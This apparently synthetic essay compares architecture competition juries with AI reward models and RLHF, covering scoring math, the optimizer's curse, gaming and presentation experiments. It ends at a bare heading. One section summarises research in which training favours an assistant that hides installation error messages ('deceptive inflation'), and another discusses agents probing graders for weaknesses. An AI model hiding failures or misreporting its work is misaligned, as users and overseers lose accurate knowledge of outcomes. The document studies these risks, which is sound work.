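# Judging by appearance: architecture competitions and AI reward models

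## How competition juries and reward models reach their verdicts

An architecture competition is a way of choosing a design, and usually its architect, by comparing several proposals for the same building. The client publishes a brief setting out what the building has to do and how a jury will judge the entries. Architects submit drawings, pictures and short texts, and the jury has to rank the proposals from these because the building doesn't exist yet. UNESCO adopted standard regulations for international competitions in 1956 and put the International Union of Architects (UIA) in charge of supervising their use.

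A reward model does a job similar to a competition jury's. It is trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, and it scores the answers a language model writes. Developers use the scores to train language models or to pick among their outputs. The people who compared the answers often could not check what mattered most, such as whether a long technical explanation was correct, so they judged by what they could see on the screen.

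In this comparison, a representation is what the evaluator sees in place of the thing in use: a scale model, a screenshot, a written answer, an AI system's report of its work, or a rendering (a computer-made, often photorealistic picture of a building that does not yet exist). Performance is how well the thing works in use, meaning a building's daylight, energy use, cost and fitness for its users, or an answer's correctness and usefulness. Appeal is the part of an evaluator's approval that comes from presentation rather than performance. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for the quality one wants, such as a calculated energy figure or a reward model's score.

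A building's beauty is different from the appeal of its picture. A museum is meant partly to be beautiful, so if the finished hall is beautiful, jurors who approve of an honest picture of it are judging how well the building performs. The sunset that the illustrator added behind the roof also wins their approval, but visitors won't see it on a wet November afternoon.

### One competition, from brief to building

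Helsinki is planning a new museum of architecture and design on its South Harbour. AD Museum's *Competition Brief New Museum of Architecture and Design Helsinki, Finland* (2024) sets out the competition rules in unusual detail. It caps construction costs at €70 million, within a total budget of €105 million, and lists the jury's criteria: architectural quality and fit with the city, the concept's value to the museum's mission, "feel and look", functionality, sustainability, and feasibility including cost. Many of these criteria concern the building's performance, which jurors may not be able to see.

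Entries for the first stage were due in August 2024. Each team submitted at most twelve A3 pages under a pseudonym and removed its name even from the file metadata. Every entry had to include four pictures, showing the building from the air, from the Market Square and from the sea, and its main interior space. The remaining pages held a summary, a mood board, a site plan, a diagram of how visitors, staff and goods would move around, and schematic floor plans. The organisers required floor areas, but no energy calculation or cost estimate.

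The organisers seem to have known how strongly pictures can influence a jury. They said the jury would care more about the overall concept than about photorealistic visualisations, and they asked for a low level of detail. Still, the first five pages, which they promised to publish for every valid entry, contained all four compulsory views and none of the floor plans.

The jury had thirteen members, eight of them architects, according to AD Museum's *Design Competition*. The others included museum directors, public officials and a designer. UIA's competition guide (2017) recommends that a technical committee first check that entries meet the formal requirements, without judging their merit. The jurors then go through the entries one by one, drop those with obvious faults and return to the promising ones for closer study. Architects on the jury explain the drawings to the lay members. UIA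 holds that jurors should judge each entry as a whole rather than add up marks for each criterion, because the criteria interact.

The City of Helsinki's *Finalists selected in design competition for Finland's new architecture and design museum* reports that the jury chose five finalists from 624 entries. At this stage the jury concentrated on the setting, the concept, the functions and how the building "feels and looks", and it valued potential for development above flawless detail. The organisers did not require an energy calculation from anyone until the jury had eliminated more than 99% of the entries.

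Juries deliberate in private, so it is hard to know what they do with all this material. For *Speaking of Architecture* (2009), the Swedish researcher Charlotte Svensson observed a smaller competition, in which nine jurors chose among four designs for a school in the town of Hagfors. They met three times, for about forty hours in all, and expanded the published criteria as they went, partly to find differences between the entries. Cost estimates arrived only at the last meeting and were unreliable because the designs were still so sketchy. The jurors made their decision by predicting, from the designs on paper, how easily the client could shrink the building to save money and whether its architects would be good partners. They inferred the second from how complete the design looked.

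Helsinki's second stage gave the jury better evidence. Each finalist received €50,000 and a critique. Archinfo reports that the public could also comment and that the organisers passed the comments on to the teams. UIA advises against consulting the public between stages because outside opinion may influence the jury. By June 2025 the teams had to produce larger-scale plans, at least four new views, an explanation of the technical systems, a digital 3D model, and carbon and energy calculations on the organisers' template. The jury was also to commission cost comparisons, plus technical studies of the best entries. UIA prefers this to asking competitors for their own cost estimates because one independent specialist will apply the same method to every design.

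A juror can learn more about performance from a calculation of this kind than from a picture, but the calculation is still a proxy. It relies on assumptions about opening hours, ventilation rates and weather, and the people who eventually run the museum may run it differently.

In September 2025 the jury announced that it had unanimously chosen Kumma, by the Helsinki practice JKMM Architects. From the start, the plan was to revise the design before building it. In Metalocus' *Kumma, winning proposal for the Museum of Architecture and Design of Finland*, the jury's chair, Mikko Aho, acknowledges that people perceive the proposal as monumental and angular, and says that the intention is to make it more approachable. Such revision is normal. UIA expects a jury to recommend changes to the winning entry and the architect to finish the design in dialogue with the client, as long as the central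 concept is kept. In Helsinki the museum's future users also take part at this stage.

Under the brief's timetable, construction starts in 2027 and the building opens in 2030. Its performance can be measured in stages. Builders' bids give the first firm prices, and daylight can be measured once the shell stands. Measuring energy use takes a full year of operation, so that the data include a winter. A post-occupancy evaluation, a study of how a finished building works for those who use it, can show whether the place suits school groups, curators and the people who move the crates. That evidence comes five years or more after the verdict, which is a normal wait for a large public building. Oodi's *Käännös” won the architectural competition for the Central Library* (2013) records that the winner of that earlier Helsinki competition was known in June 2013, and the library opened in 2018. Researchers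 can check some qualities on the drawings much sooner, as they did for a school competition in Austria.

Sometimes a competition produces no building at all. The competition to extend Stockholm's City Library drew 1,170 proposals, and six went through to a second phase, but the city abandoned the project in 2009 for financial reasons (Rönn, Kazemian and Andersson, *The Architectural Competition*, 2010). Losing designs are hardly ever built either, so even a thorough study of a finished winner can't show whether the runner-up would have been the better building.

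### From preferences to a score

Developers use reward models because, for most requests, they can't write down a formula for a good answer. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert therefore calls people's preferences a "proxy signal" for the real goal. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that a reward model scores highly.

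A reward model is trained on pairs of answers to the same request, where a person has picked the better answer in each pair. Lambert's *Lecture 2* gives the example of a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. One answer says that molecules in the atmosphere scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other says that light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff". Anyone would choose the scattering answer, which is both more informative and better written, but the data record only that it won. The record would be the same if the rater knew no physics and just liked the confident phrasing.

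The next step turns thousands of such choices into scores, using a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Suppose every answer has a hidden strength, a positive number. If answer A has strength a and answer B has strength b, the model assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = a / (a + b).

Neural networks naturally put out numbers that can be negative as well as positive, so let a = e^r(A) and b = e^r(B), where r is the score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^r(A) gives

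P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)).

The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88%, and three points 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to both scores changes nothing. A score therefore has meaning only relative to other scores, unlike a mark out of ten, and a two-point lead gives the same probability whether both answers are dreadful or excellent.

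The reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, the score r, at the end of an answer. For each pair of answers, training minimises the loss −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The loss is about 0.13 if the model already scores the chosen answer two points higher, and about 2.13 if it scores the rejected answer two points higher, in which case training adjusts the model much more strongly. After training on enough pairs, the model can score answers that no person has looked at.

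A reward model's single score reflects many things. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the annotator's culture and the interface they used. Preferences may also not fit on a single scale. If someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce those preferences, because A's score would have to be greater than itself. Lambert says that essentially none of the conditions needed to justify a single score hold in RLHF. The case for asking people anyway is that judging is much easier than making, so a person can often tell which of two answers is better without being able to write the better one. Competitions rely on the same assumption, since few jurors could have drawn the winning scheme.

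Developers can use the finished scores with a light or a heavy hand. Best-of-N sampling is the light way: generate N answers, score them all and show the user the top one. The language model stays as it was. In rejection sampling, developers go on to train the model on the top-scoring answers. RLHF proper adjusts the model to maximise

average r(x, y) − β × KL(new model, starting model),

where x is a request, y is the model's answer, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's spread of likely answers has moved from where it began. The constant β sets the price of moving. Developers include this penalty partly because the score is only a proxy, and pushing a proxy too hard can end in overoptimization, where the quality it stood for stops rising or falls.

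Unlike a reward model, an AI judge is an ordinary language model that a developer prompts to score or compare outputs, often against written criteria. Under the standard prompt that Lambert reproduces, the model must act as an impartial judge, explain its reasoning, and then choose one of two answers or declare a tie. A developer can set this up in an afternoon without any preference data. An AI judge is closer to a jury with a brief, while a reward model is more like a statistical imitation of how past juries voted. The two overlap in practice, because developers also use AI judges to produce the preference pairs on which they train reward models.

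Some tasks need none of this guesswork, because a program can run code against tests or compare the answer to a math problem with the known one. Developers can then reward performance directly. Reward models and AI judges matter most where no such check exists or it costs too much.

### A promise and a product

An architecture jury judges renderings of a building that the public will get only after years of redesign and construction. A written answer from an AI may itself be the product. When someone asks for a poem or an explanation of inflation, the rater judges the same text the reader receives, and anyone with the time and knowledge can find its faults immediately. Presentation is harder to separate from quality in a written answer, though, because clear headings may help the reader and are then part of how well the answer works. Other AI output is more like a rendering: when a system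 reports that it has fixed a program and that all the tests pass, the report only represents the program that the user will depend on.

If a school that wins a competition turns out to have dark classrooms, the jury may have chosen the wrong entry, passing over a brighter rival even though the drawings of both were accurate. Or the finished building may differ from what the jury saw, because the client cut the tall windows to save money or the illustrator lit the rooms in a way the sun never could. Or there may have been no brighter rival, because every office had learned that pictures win and had shifted effort from performance to appeal, spending its last three weeks on renderings instead of daylight studies. In that case, even a perfect jury could only have picked the best of the poor entries.

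The result is the same dark room in each case, but the evidence needed is different. Showing that a choice was wrong requires some measure of how the losing entries would have performed. Checking delivery requires comparing the original picture with the finished place, though a difference isn't always a loss, since Kumma's architects are supposed to depart from what the jury saw. A shift of effort can't be detected from a single competition, because it shows only in how makers' work changes once they know what the evaluator likes.

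AI systems can fail in each of these ways. Best-of-N sampling can pick a polished wrong answer over a plain correct one. A report can describe work that was never done. The two fields differ most in how the shift toward appeal happens. Architects adapt to juries slowly, by studying past winners and deciding what to spend their time on. RLHF repeatedly adjusts the model itself toward whatever raises the score, and if a confident tone raises it more easily than getting the facts right, training will tend to produce a confident tone.

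## Formal models of choosing by appearance

Suppose 64 offices enter a competition, and the jury gives each entry a score S = V + A, where V is its quality, meaning how well the building would perform, and A is its appeal. V and A each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and they are independent, so good buildings are no more likely than bad ones to come with good pictures. The jury picks the entry with the highest score.

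It takes three steps to work out how good the winner is. Variances of independent quantities add up, so S has variance 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 64 draws from a standard bell curve is 2.34 on average, so the top score is about 2.34 × 1.41, or 3.3. And because quality and appeal vary equally, a high score is on average half quality and half appeal:

expected V given S = S × var(V) / (var(V) + var(A)) = S / 2.

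The winner's expected quality is therefore about 1.66. A jury that could see quality directly would get 2.34, and a jury that drew lots would get 0, the average of the field. Choosing by the score captures about 70% of what a perfect jury would gain over a lottery. A building of quality 1.66 is better than roughly 95% of entries.

Suppose the offices differ more in presentation, perhaps because some can afford a famous illustrator, and the variance of A triples. S then has variance 4 and standard deviation 2, and the expected top score rises to about 4.7. On average, only a quarter of that score is quality, so the winner's expected quality drops to about 1.17. The client gets a worse building even though the jury is more impressed, but it is still much better than a random draw would give on average.

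Both versions of the example treat quality and appeal as unrelated, but in practice they may be related. If talented offices tend to be good at both, with a correlation of 0.5 between V and A, the winner is better than it would be if the two were unrelated. If making pictures takes time away from designing the building, the correlation may be negative, which would make the winner worse.

| Case (64 entries) | Average top score | Winner's expected quality |
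|---|---|---|
| All entries equally appealing | 2.3 | 2.34 |
| Appeal varies as much as quality, unrelated to it | 3.3 | 1.66 |
| Variance of appeal tripled | 4.7 | 1.17 |
| Equal variances, correlation +0.5 | 4.1 | 2.03 |
| Equal variances, correlation −0.5 | 2.3 | 1.17 |

The highest-scoring entry would always be the best building if all entries had equal appeal, or if appeal always rose with quality. The same calculation applies to best-of-64 sampling with a reward model.

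### The optimizer's curse

A jury that read the winning score of 3.3 as a forecast of quality would be disappointed by about 1.7 points. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that picking the highest estimate causes some disappointment even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning that each option's errors average out to zero. An option is more likely to come top when its error raises its score, so the disappointment occurs even if nobody cheats or tries to impress.

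If three options are all worth exactly 0 and each is estimated with an error whose standard deviation is 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chooser expects 0.85 and gets 0. This expected disappointment grows to about 2 with 30 options, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*. It shrinks when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper puts it at 0.54 when the true values lie one standard deviation apart, and the chooser then finds the best option 73% of the time. When the values lie two standard deviations apart, the expected disappointment is 0.21 and the chooser finds the best option 92% of the time. The original paper had understated the disappointment in these two cases, at 0.22 and 0.05.

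Their remedy is to pull each estimate toward the value expected beforehand, pulling noisier estimates more strongly. Halving the scores of the 64 entries does this. The ranking stays the same because all the scores are equally noisy, so the client chooses the same building, but with a more realistic idea of how good it is.

When some estimates are noisier than others, the correction can change which option is chosen. A commenter on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* described a game with ten boxes of gold coins. One box had an exact label, which read 50. The other nine labels could be off by as much as 19 coins either way, and they read between 36 and 60. All nine of those boxes held 45 coins, so anyone who chose the box marked 60 got five fewer coins than the box marked 50 held. Other commenters asked where the prior expectation is supposed to come from. That is a fair complaint,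 because a jury choosing a one-off opera house has little to base one on.

Companies face the same problem when they test product changes on random groups of users and launch the ones that did best. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that trials of the changes selected for launch often overstate their effects. The launched changes will tend to disappoint unless the estimates contain no error or people already discount them correctly.

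### When makers respond to the score

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The optimizer's curse is a mild case, because a point of score still corresponds to half a point of quality, for the winner as for everyone else, and the only mistake is to treat the score as the quality. The problem is worse when entrants learn what the jury rewards and change their work, because this can weaken the link between score and quality.

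Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out when rewarding measured performance does more harm than good. In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them, usually with noise. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of measured performance. In the main version, the worker's burden depends only on total effort, so more attention to one task makes attention to the others more burdensome. They also assume that people enjoy working up to a point and will do that much without a bonus.

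One of their examples is a contractor remodelling a home. The owner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time, but not his courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice, and in the model the job is worthless without these. If the owner pays any bonus for speed, the contractor puts all his effort into speed and the job is worth nothing. On a fixed wage, he does as much work as he enjoys and divides it as the owner asks. So the owner does best to pay no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

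That is an extreme case. With more general costs, a perfect measure of task 1 and no measure of task 2, the best bonus for task 1 is

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂,

as long as the worker does some of both. B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on each task. C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the cost of extra effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how fast the cost of extra effort on task 2 climbs as the worker does more of it. If B₁ and B₂ are both 1 and the ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.6, the best bonus is 0.4. If effort on one task makes the other easier and the ratio is −0.6, the best bonus is 1.6.

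In a competition the commission is the bonus, and the jury awards it for what it can see in the drawings. The €50,000 that each Helsinki finalist received was more like a fixed wage, but it was probably small next to the fees on a €105 million museum. Whether rewarding the drawings harms the building depends on the sign of C₁₂, which is to say on whether work on the presentation makes work on the design harder or easier. Drawing an accurate interior view can force an architect to work out where the light comes from, while three weeks spent on sunsets won't improve the building. If most presentation work is like the interior view, rewarding pictures will improve buildings too.

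A developer can't give a language model the equivalent of a fixed wage, because training works through the reward. But a large penalty β for moving away from the starting model similarly weakens the score's influence on the model.

Holmstrom and Milgrom cite field evidence from outside design. In the electronics industry, for example, the difficulty of measuring individual sales was the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales staff or used independent agents. This fits the model, but staffing a sales force is very different from judging an architecture competition.

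Offices also differ in how easily they can make a scheme look good. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, model people who differ in their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were judging them, and in their gaming ability, which is how easily they can push that action higher. Observers see only the action, and as the stakes rise, they learn more from it about people's gaming ability and less about their natural action.

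A much simpler calculation than theirs illustrates the effect. Let each office's score be its natural level plus k times its gaming ability, where k grows with the stakes and the two traits are independent with variance 1. The natural level then accounts for 1/(1 + k²) of the variance in scores, which is half when k is 1, a quarter when k is 1.73 (the tripled variance in the table) and a tenth when k is 3. If all offices were equally good at gaming, every score would rise by the same amount and the ranking would stay correct, but the offices would have wasted a lot of work.

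Frankel and Kartik also find that showing the actions to more observers can leave the existing ones worse informed. Helsinki's organisers promised to publish the first five pages of every valid entry, so architects may have been drawing for future clients as well as the jury.

An evaluator can make gaming harder by keeping the test secret. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues study this for AI benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. A published test would do no harm if it covered every task that matters to society, but they assume that the evaluator knows only some of those tasks. They prove that an evaluator who publishes a fixed test then cannot guarantee that the developer will build the model that serves society best. If the evaluator instead draws a task at random from a private set, the developer has to prepare for every task it believes might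 come up, and the loss to society depends on how far those beliefs are from what people need. Each round reveals some information, though, so a developer that sees enough draws from the same set can specialise again.

### Kreiner's simulation of luck

Juries may unintentionally keep their criteria secret because they don't know them yet. Kristian Kreiner, an organisation researcher at Copenhagen Business School, sat on a jury that chose among eight designs for turning an old factory into a university building. In his chapter of the volume that Rönn and colleagues edited, he describes a losing team that took an illustrative floor plan in the brief as a requirement and struggled to fit in a full-size auditorium. The jury didn't penalise the winners for drawing a smaller one. It had serious doubts about their glass south façade, including its waterproofing, shading and economics, but invited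 them to rework it. Kreiner thinks the jury could just as well have rejected the design for those reasons. On his account, a jury settles its criteria while choosing, so an architect can't know beforehand which decisions will turn out to be mistakes.

He then simulated competitions under this assumption, running ten series of 50 competitions among the same eight firms. In each competition, every firm draws a random number, which represents the firm's uneven performance and the jury's unpredictable reading. The firm's strategy converts the number into a rating from 1 to 12, and the highest rating wins. Firms that follow the brief closely get steady ratings, while those that treat it as inspiration do worse on average but occasionally do extremely well.

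Over the 500 competitions the wins evened out, and Kreiner found no strategy that won more often than the others. Yet in the first run the boldest firm took a very large share of the wins, purely by luck. If eight firms have equal chances in 50 competitions, each can expect about six wins, but the luckiest will typically have around ten and the unluckiest around three. Studying the firm with ten wins would reveal no reason for its success other than luck. Strategy did affect ratings, however, and the jury rated the bold firms' winning entries more highly than those of other firms.

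Kreiner built randomness into the simulation and gave all firms equal talent, so the results are not evidence that real competitions are lotteries. They do show that a long list of prizes is weak evidence of a firm's talent. The finding that boldness doesn't reduce a firm's wins also depends on the averages and spreads he chose for each strategy.

Another limitation is that the simulation represents the jury's ratings but not how the finished building works. In terms of S = V + A, a bold strategy widens the spread of S. The client gains if the extra spread is in quality (V), but will be more disappointed if it is in appeal (A). Luck would do no harm if all the entries would perform equally well. That may be roughly true of a strong shortlist, but it is hard to believe of 624 first-stage entries.

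Kreiner advises architects to stop guessing what the jury wants and design what they think is best. This is close to Truong and colleagues' result that an unpredictable test broadens effort. But it works only if architects are uncertain about all of the jury's preferences. An office that believes every jury likes a striking picture, whatever its other preferences, still has a good reason to spend its time on the picture.

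### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

In the worked example appeal was just there, as a random extra. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, derive it from what the evaluator can't see. In their model of RLHF, an AI system does something with a true value G. The evaluator sees only part of it, forms a belief about the rest, and compares two episodes by the value each one seems to have. The choices follow the same sigmoid rule as in the Bradley–Terry model. Lang and colleagues prove that RLHF then rewards the apparent value, G_obs, and that unlimited comparison data would not fix this. (The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations.)

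Their main example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a working installation is worth 5, a failure with a visible error is worth −5, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −6 because the user will waste time discovering it. Suppose also that an evaluator who sees a clean log believes there is an 80% chance that the installation worked. The evaluator then values the clean log at 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−6) = 2.8. Training therefore favours hiding the error when an installation fails, because this raises the apparent value from −5 to 2.8, even though it lowers the true value from −5 to −6.

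Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The opposite failure is overjustification, in which the system pays a real cost to look as good as it is, for instance by filling the screen with log messages to prove that it did the work. They prove that if RLHF settles on behaviour that is worse than the best available, at least one of the two must be present. The reason takes one line of arithmetic:

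apparent value = true value + overestimate − underestimate.

If a behaviour looks at least as good as the best behaviour but is actually worse, the evaluator must either overestimate it more or underestimate it less than the best one. An architect who leaves the ventilation ducts out of the rendering is relying on the jury to overestimate the design. One who spends a week on diagrams to convince the jury that a sound plan works is reducing the jury's underestimate, but loses a week that could have gone into improving the design.

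The problem disappears if evaluators see everything relevant. It also disappears if they know exactly how the system behaves and reason perfectly about the consequences, because they would then know how often failures occur despite a clean log and discount clean logs accordingly. Lang and colleagues call the second case unrealistic. A juror who has seen enough renderings to ignore the evening sun in them is making a rough version of the same correction.

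### Searching for the highest grade

Some alignment researchers extend the optimizer's curse into an argument against building any agent whose sole aim is to find plans that a grader rates highly, even if the grader is good. Such an agent pursues high grades regardless of whether the plans have the quality the grades are supposed to measure. Every grader makes mistakes, the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, and a thorough search will find the mistakes. The researchers doubt that a smarter grader would help much, since a capable agent can study the grader and look for its weaknesses.

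The bell-curve example doesn't show this, because in it a larger field always gives a better winner. Going from 64 entries to Helsinki's 624 raises the winner's expected quality from 1.66 to about 2.2. But this depends on very large amounts of appeal being very rare. Suppose one entry in fifty, regardless of its quality, contains a trick that adds 10 points to its score. With ten entries, the winner's expected quality is about 0.90, because a trick seldom turns up. With 64 entries, there is a 73% chance that at least one entry contains a trick, in which case a tricked entry wins, and expected quality falls to about 0.63. With several hundred entries, quality recovers somewhat because the tricked entries start to compete with one another, unless the larger search also turns up better tricks.

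Critics reply that planning means comparing plans, and that an agent that gives this up may lose to one that doesn't. People also manage to evaluate proposals written to please them, as grant-makers do by checking harder. The researchers who oppose grade-seeking agents object to making the grade itself the goal and searching everywhere for a high one. They don't object to ordinary comparison, such as thinking of three plans and choosing the most promising.

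It is still disputed how many damaging tricks an ordinary search can find, and no formula can settle that. The search is safe if the grader makes no serious errors on the plans the search considers. Best-of-64 sampling considers only answers that the language model was already fairly likely to write. RLHF can move the model toward answers that it would almost never have written before, where the reward model has had less chance to learn from people's choices. Experimenters have measured how the quality of such answers can fall while the score keeps rising.

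## Experiments in which people judge the same content presented differently

The formal models are based on the assumption that a good picture adds to an entry's score. An experimenter can test this by showing the same design in different ways to randomly assigned groups and comparing their ratings. If the ratings differ, the presentation caused the difference. Real competitions don't allow this comparison because each office draws its own scheme, so each design is presented only one way.

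### Toasters, chairs and telephones

Kudrowitz, Te and Wallace (2012), in *The influence of sketch quality on perception of product-idea creativity*, had four people with different levels of drawing skill sketch the same four ideas for a toaster. Each of 360 reviewers then saw one sketch of each idea and ranked the ideas for creativity. Reviewers were 2.3 times more likely to rank an idea as the most creative when they saw it in the best class of sketch.

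The reviewers were supposed to rate the idea and ignore the drawing, so most of this effect is probably due to the drawings' appeal. Some of it may be due to clarity, because a better sketch can make an idea easier to understand, and a reviewer who can't work out what a toaster does has no reason to call it inventive. Creativity is also a matter of opinion, so the experimenters could tell that the rankings depended on who drew the sketches, but not which rankings were right.

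Macomber and Yang (2011), in *The Role of Sketch Finish and Style in User Responses to Early Stage Design Concepts*, used drawings that were more alike. One student drew a cube, a chair and a Motorola phone in eight styles, tracing over the same outline so that the shapes matched. Online workers ranked four drawings of one object from least to most liked, giving 584 usable responses. Among the shaded drawings, a clean hand sketch ranked highest for all three objects and a rough one ranked lowest. For the phone, the clean sketch averaged 3.47 on a scale where 4 is best, and the rough sketch averaged 2.02. A computer model of the phone averaged only 2.11, although it took two hours to make and the clean sketch took seven minutes. People therefore don't always prefer the more polished image, at least with the computer graphics of 2011.

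These people were ranking pictures, though. Macomber and Yang deliberately left the question open, and someone can prefer one drawing of a phone to another without thinking the phone itself is better.

In *The effect of sketch and render quality and design experience*, Detchprohm, Schauer and colleagues (2025) did ask about the products, and their results differed from those of the toaster experiment. They showed 91 engineering students sets of four coffee makers, four washing devices or four pairs of scissors, each drawn to a different level of finish. The students had about 12 seconds to rank each set on a question about function or about their own preference. Products did not rank steadily higher on function as the drawings became more finished. Preferences did vary with the level of finish, but students favoured products drawn at intermediate levels.

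Familiarity may explain the difference. Anyone who has used a French press knows how it works, even if the drawing is bad, but the toasters were new ideas that reviewers could judge only from the sketches. A competition entry is more like the toasters in this respect.

How much a client loses by favoring good drawing depends on whether people who draw well also design well. In the example of the 64 entries, this is the correlation between appeal and quality. Macomber and Yang cite two earlier studies with different results. Yang and Cham found no relation between the realism of engineers' sketches and the quality of the resulting designs, while Song and Agogino found a link between design outcomes and the use of shaded and three-dimensional sketches.

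Kornish and Jones (2021) found a similar problem with written product ideas, which people rate as more creative when the descriptions are longer. They attribute this to the effort of reading and an impression of complexity. They advise companies that collect ideas from the public either to fix the length of the descriptions or to correct for it statistically. Helsinki's limit of twelve A3 pages is an example of the first approach, although the quality of presentation can still vary within those pages.

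### One plaza in four simulations

Kau and Ribe, with two colleagues at the University of Oregon, ran an experiment closer to architecture. For *Gains in the Reliability of Landscape Simulations Due to Greater Realism or Dynamic Exploration?* they drew up a new design for a small city plaza in Eugene, Oregon, and made four simulations of it. Two were sets of still views, and two were models people could walk through with a mouse and arrow keys. Each pair had one version with crude trees and shrubs and one with realistic ones. In an online survey, 132 people rated every version from 1 to 10 for beauty, coherence (how easily they could make sense of the layout), realism, and how much they would like to come back.

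People generally rated the more realistic versions higher. Being able to walk around didn't raise the ratings, and it tended to lower them among people without design training, perhaps because they were busy with the controls.

The survey's order has a flaw. Everyone saw crude stills, then realistic stills, then the crude walk-through and finally the realistic one. Kau and colleagues chose this order because a realistic version might make a crude one look worse by comparison, but the crude walk-through still came straight after the realistic stills. People without design training liked the realistic stills most and the crude walk-through least. So the ratings didn't simply rise as people grew to like the plaza, but the contrast may have exaggerated the effect of realism.

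The higher ratings weren't obviously mistaken, either. The design depended heavily on layers of colourful planting, which viewers can't appreciate when it appears as green blobs. The realistic version may have corrected an underestimate or produced an overestimate. Kau and colleagues acknowledge that finding out would require a finished plaza and ratings from its visitors. They measured reliability, meaning whether different viewers agree and whether different simulations of one design get the same rating. Reliable ratings can still be inaccurate, because all the viewers could make the same error.

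In *99 volumes later*, a review of research on landscape visualisation, Lange (2011) warns that a plan can look entirely plausible on a screen but feel and work quite differently as a real space. For example, people will rate a picture of a beautiful view next to a motorway or a waste dump highly because it leaves out the noise and smell. He also thinks that realistic images suit early designs poorly, since they show many details that the designers haven't decided yet as if they were settled. He thinks more abstract pictures would be more honest, but says that this needs more experiments.

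In *Effect of visual quality and animation of concept representations*, Buskermolen Ozcelik, Terken and colleagues (2015) showed 48 people an idea for a hospital room that adapts to its patient, as stills or an animation, in a sketchy or a refined style. They concluded that refined images can be more helpful when designers want definite judgements. A first-stage jury needs a definite judgement, but the design is still mostly undecided, which is a reason to use sketchy images instead.

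### Picking winners with the sound off

There was no way to tell which ratings of the toasters or the plaza were correct. In studies of music competitions, researchers can at least compare people's judgements with the competition results.

In *Sight over sound in the judgment of music performance* (2013), Tsay played people six-second clips of the three finalists in each of ten classical music competitions and asked them to pick the winner. Novices who watched silent video did clearly better than the one in three expected from guessing, while those who heard the sound, with or without video, did no better than guessing. Most people hadn't expected this. When Tsay offered a bonus for correct answers and let people choose their recordings, 58.5% chose sound alone. Even people who saw only moving outlines of the players picked the winner 49% of the time.

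An answer counted as correct if it matched the original jury's decision, and those jurors could see the players. Stage manner may have swayed the jurors, in which case viewers of the silent videos who were swayed by it too would agree with them regardless of how well anyone played. Or the best musicians may also move in a recognisable way. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and it has no independent measure of the playing.

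In one experiment, professional musicians who heard the clips without pictures picked the winner only 20.5% of the time, when guessing would have given about 33%. The losers must often have sounded better to them in those particular six seconds, which raises the question of how much the results depend on the choice of clips.

Mehr, Scannell and Winner (2018), in *Sight-over-sound judgments of music performances are replicable effects with limited interpretability*, found that Tsay's result depended heavily on the choice of clips. They replicated it, though more weakly, with nine of her ten sets of clips. With new clips that paired winners with runners-up, silent viewers did no better than chance. When they instead paired winners with players eliminated in earlier rounds, to make the difference in playing easier to hear, the pattern reversed.

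The most careful positive result comes from *When eyes outvote ears* (Vogt, Gutzmann and Kopiez, 2026). It used four violin competitions in which the three contestants played the same passage and were filmed from similar angles. The 104 participants again did best with silent video.

| Experiment | Guessing | Sound only | Silent video | Video with sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsay, novices | 33% | 29% | 46% | 35% |
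| Tsay, professional musicians | 33% | 26% | 47% | 30% |
| Mehr and colleagues, Tsay's clips | 33% | 30% | 39% | 36% |
| Mehr and colleagues, winner or runner-up | 50% | 45% | 51% | 43% |
| Mehr and colleagues, winner or early loser | 50% | 68% | 45% | 64% |
| Vogt and colleagues, matched violin clips | 33% | 35% | 51% | 38% |

With only four competitions, one or two expressive winners could account for much of the 51%. Wilbiks and Yi (2022) failed to find the effect in *Musical Novices Are Unable to Judge Musical Quality from Brief Video Clips*, where 96 novices watched silent clips of ensembles from a later study by Tsay and got 35% right. The effect seems to occur with some sets of clips but not others.

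How closely matched the players are may explain part of this. Chiba, Ozaki and colleagues (2023) expected people to judge closely matched players better by sight and unequal ones better by sound. They tested 155 people on recordings of piano and of Tsugaru shamisen, a Japanese folk instrument. The advantage of sight over sound shifted in the expected direction for both instruments, but the results supported only two of their four specific predictions.

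This is the result to expect from the formula S = V + A. When the candidates are nearly equal in quality, small differences in appeal decide the ranking, and the wrong choice is only slightly worse than the right one. That would be reassuring for competitions, but it depends on the judges being able to perceive quality. Listeners could hear which violinist or pianist was weaker once the sound was on. A juror looking at a rendering of a classroom has no comparable way to check, because a dark room and a bright one can look equally sunny on the page. Appeal could then decide between entries that differ greatly in quality.

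### Fluent lecturers

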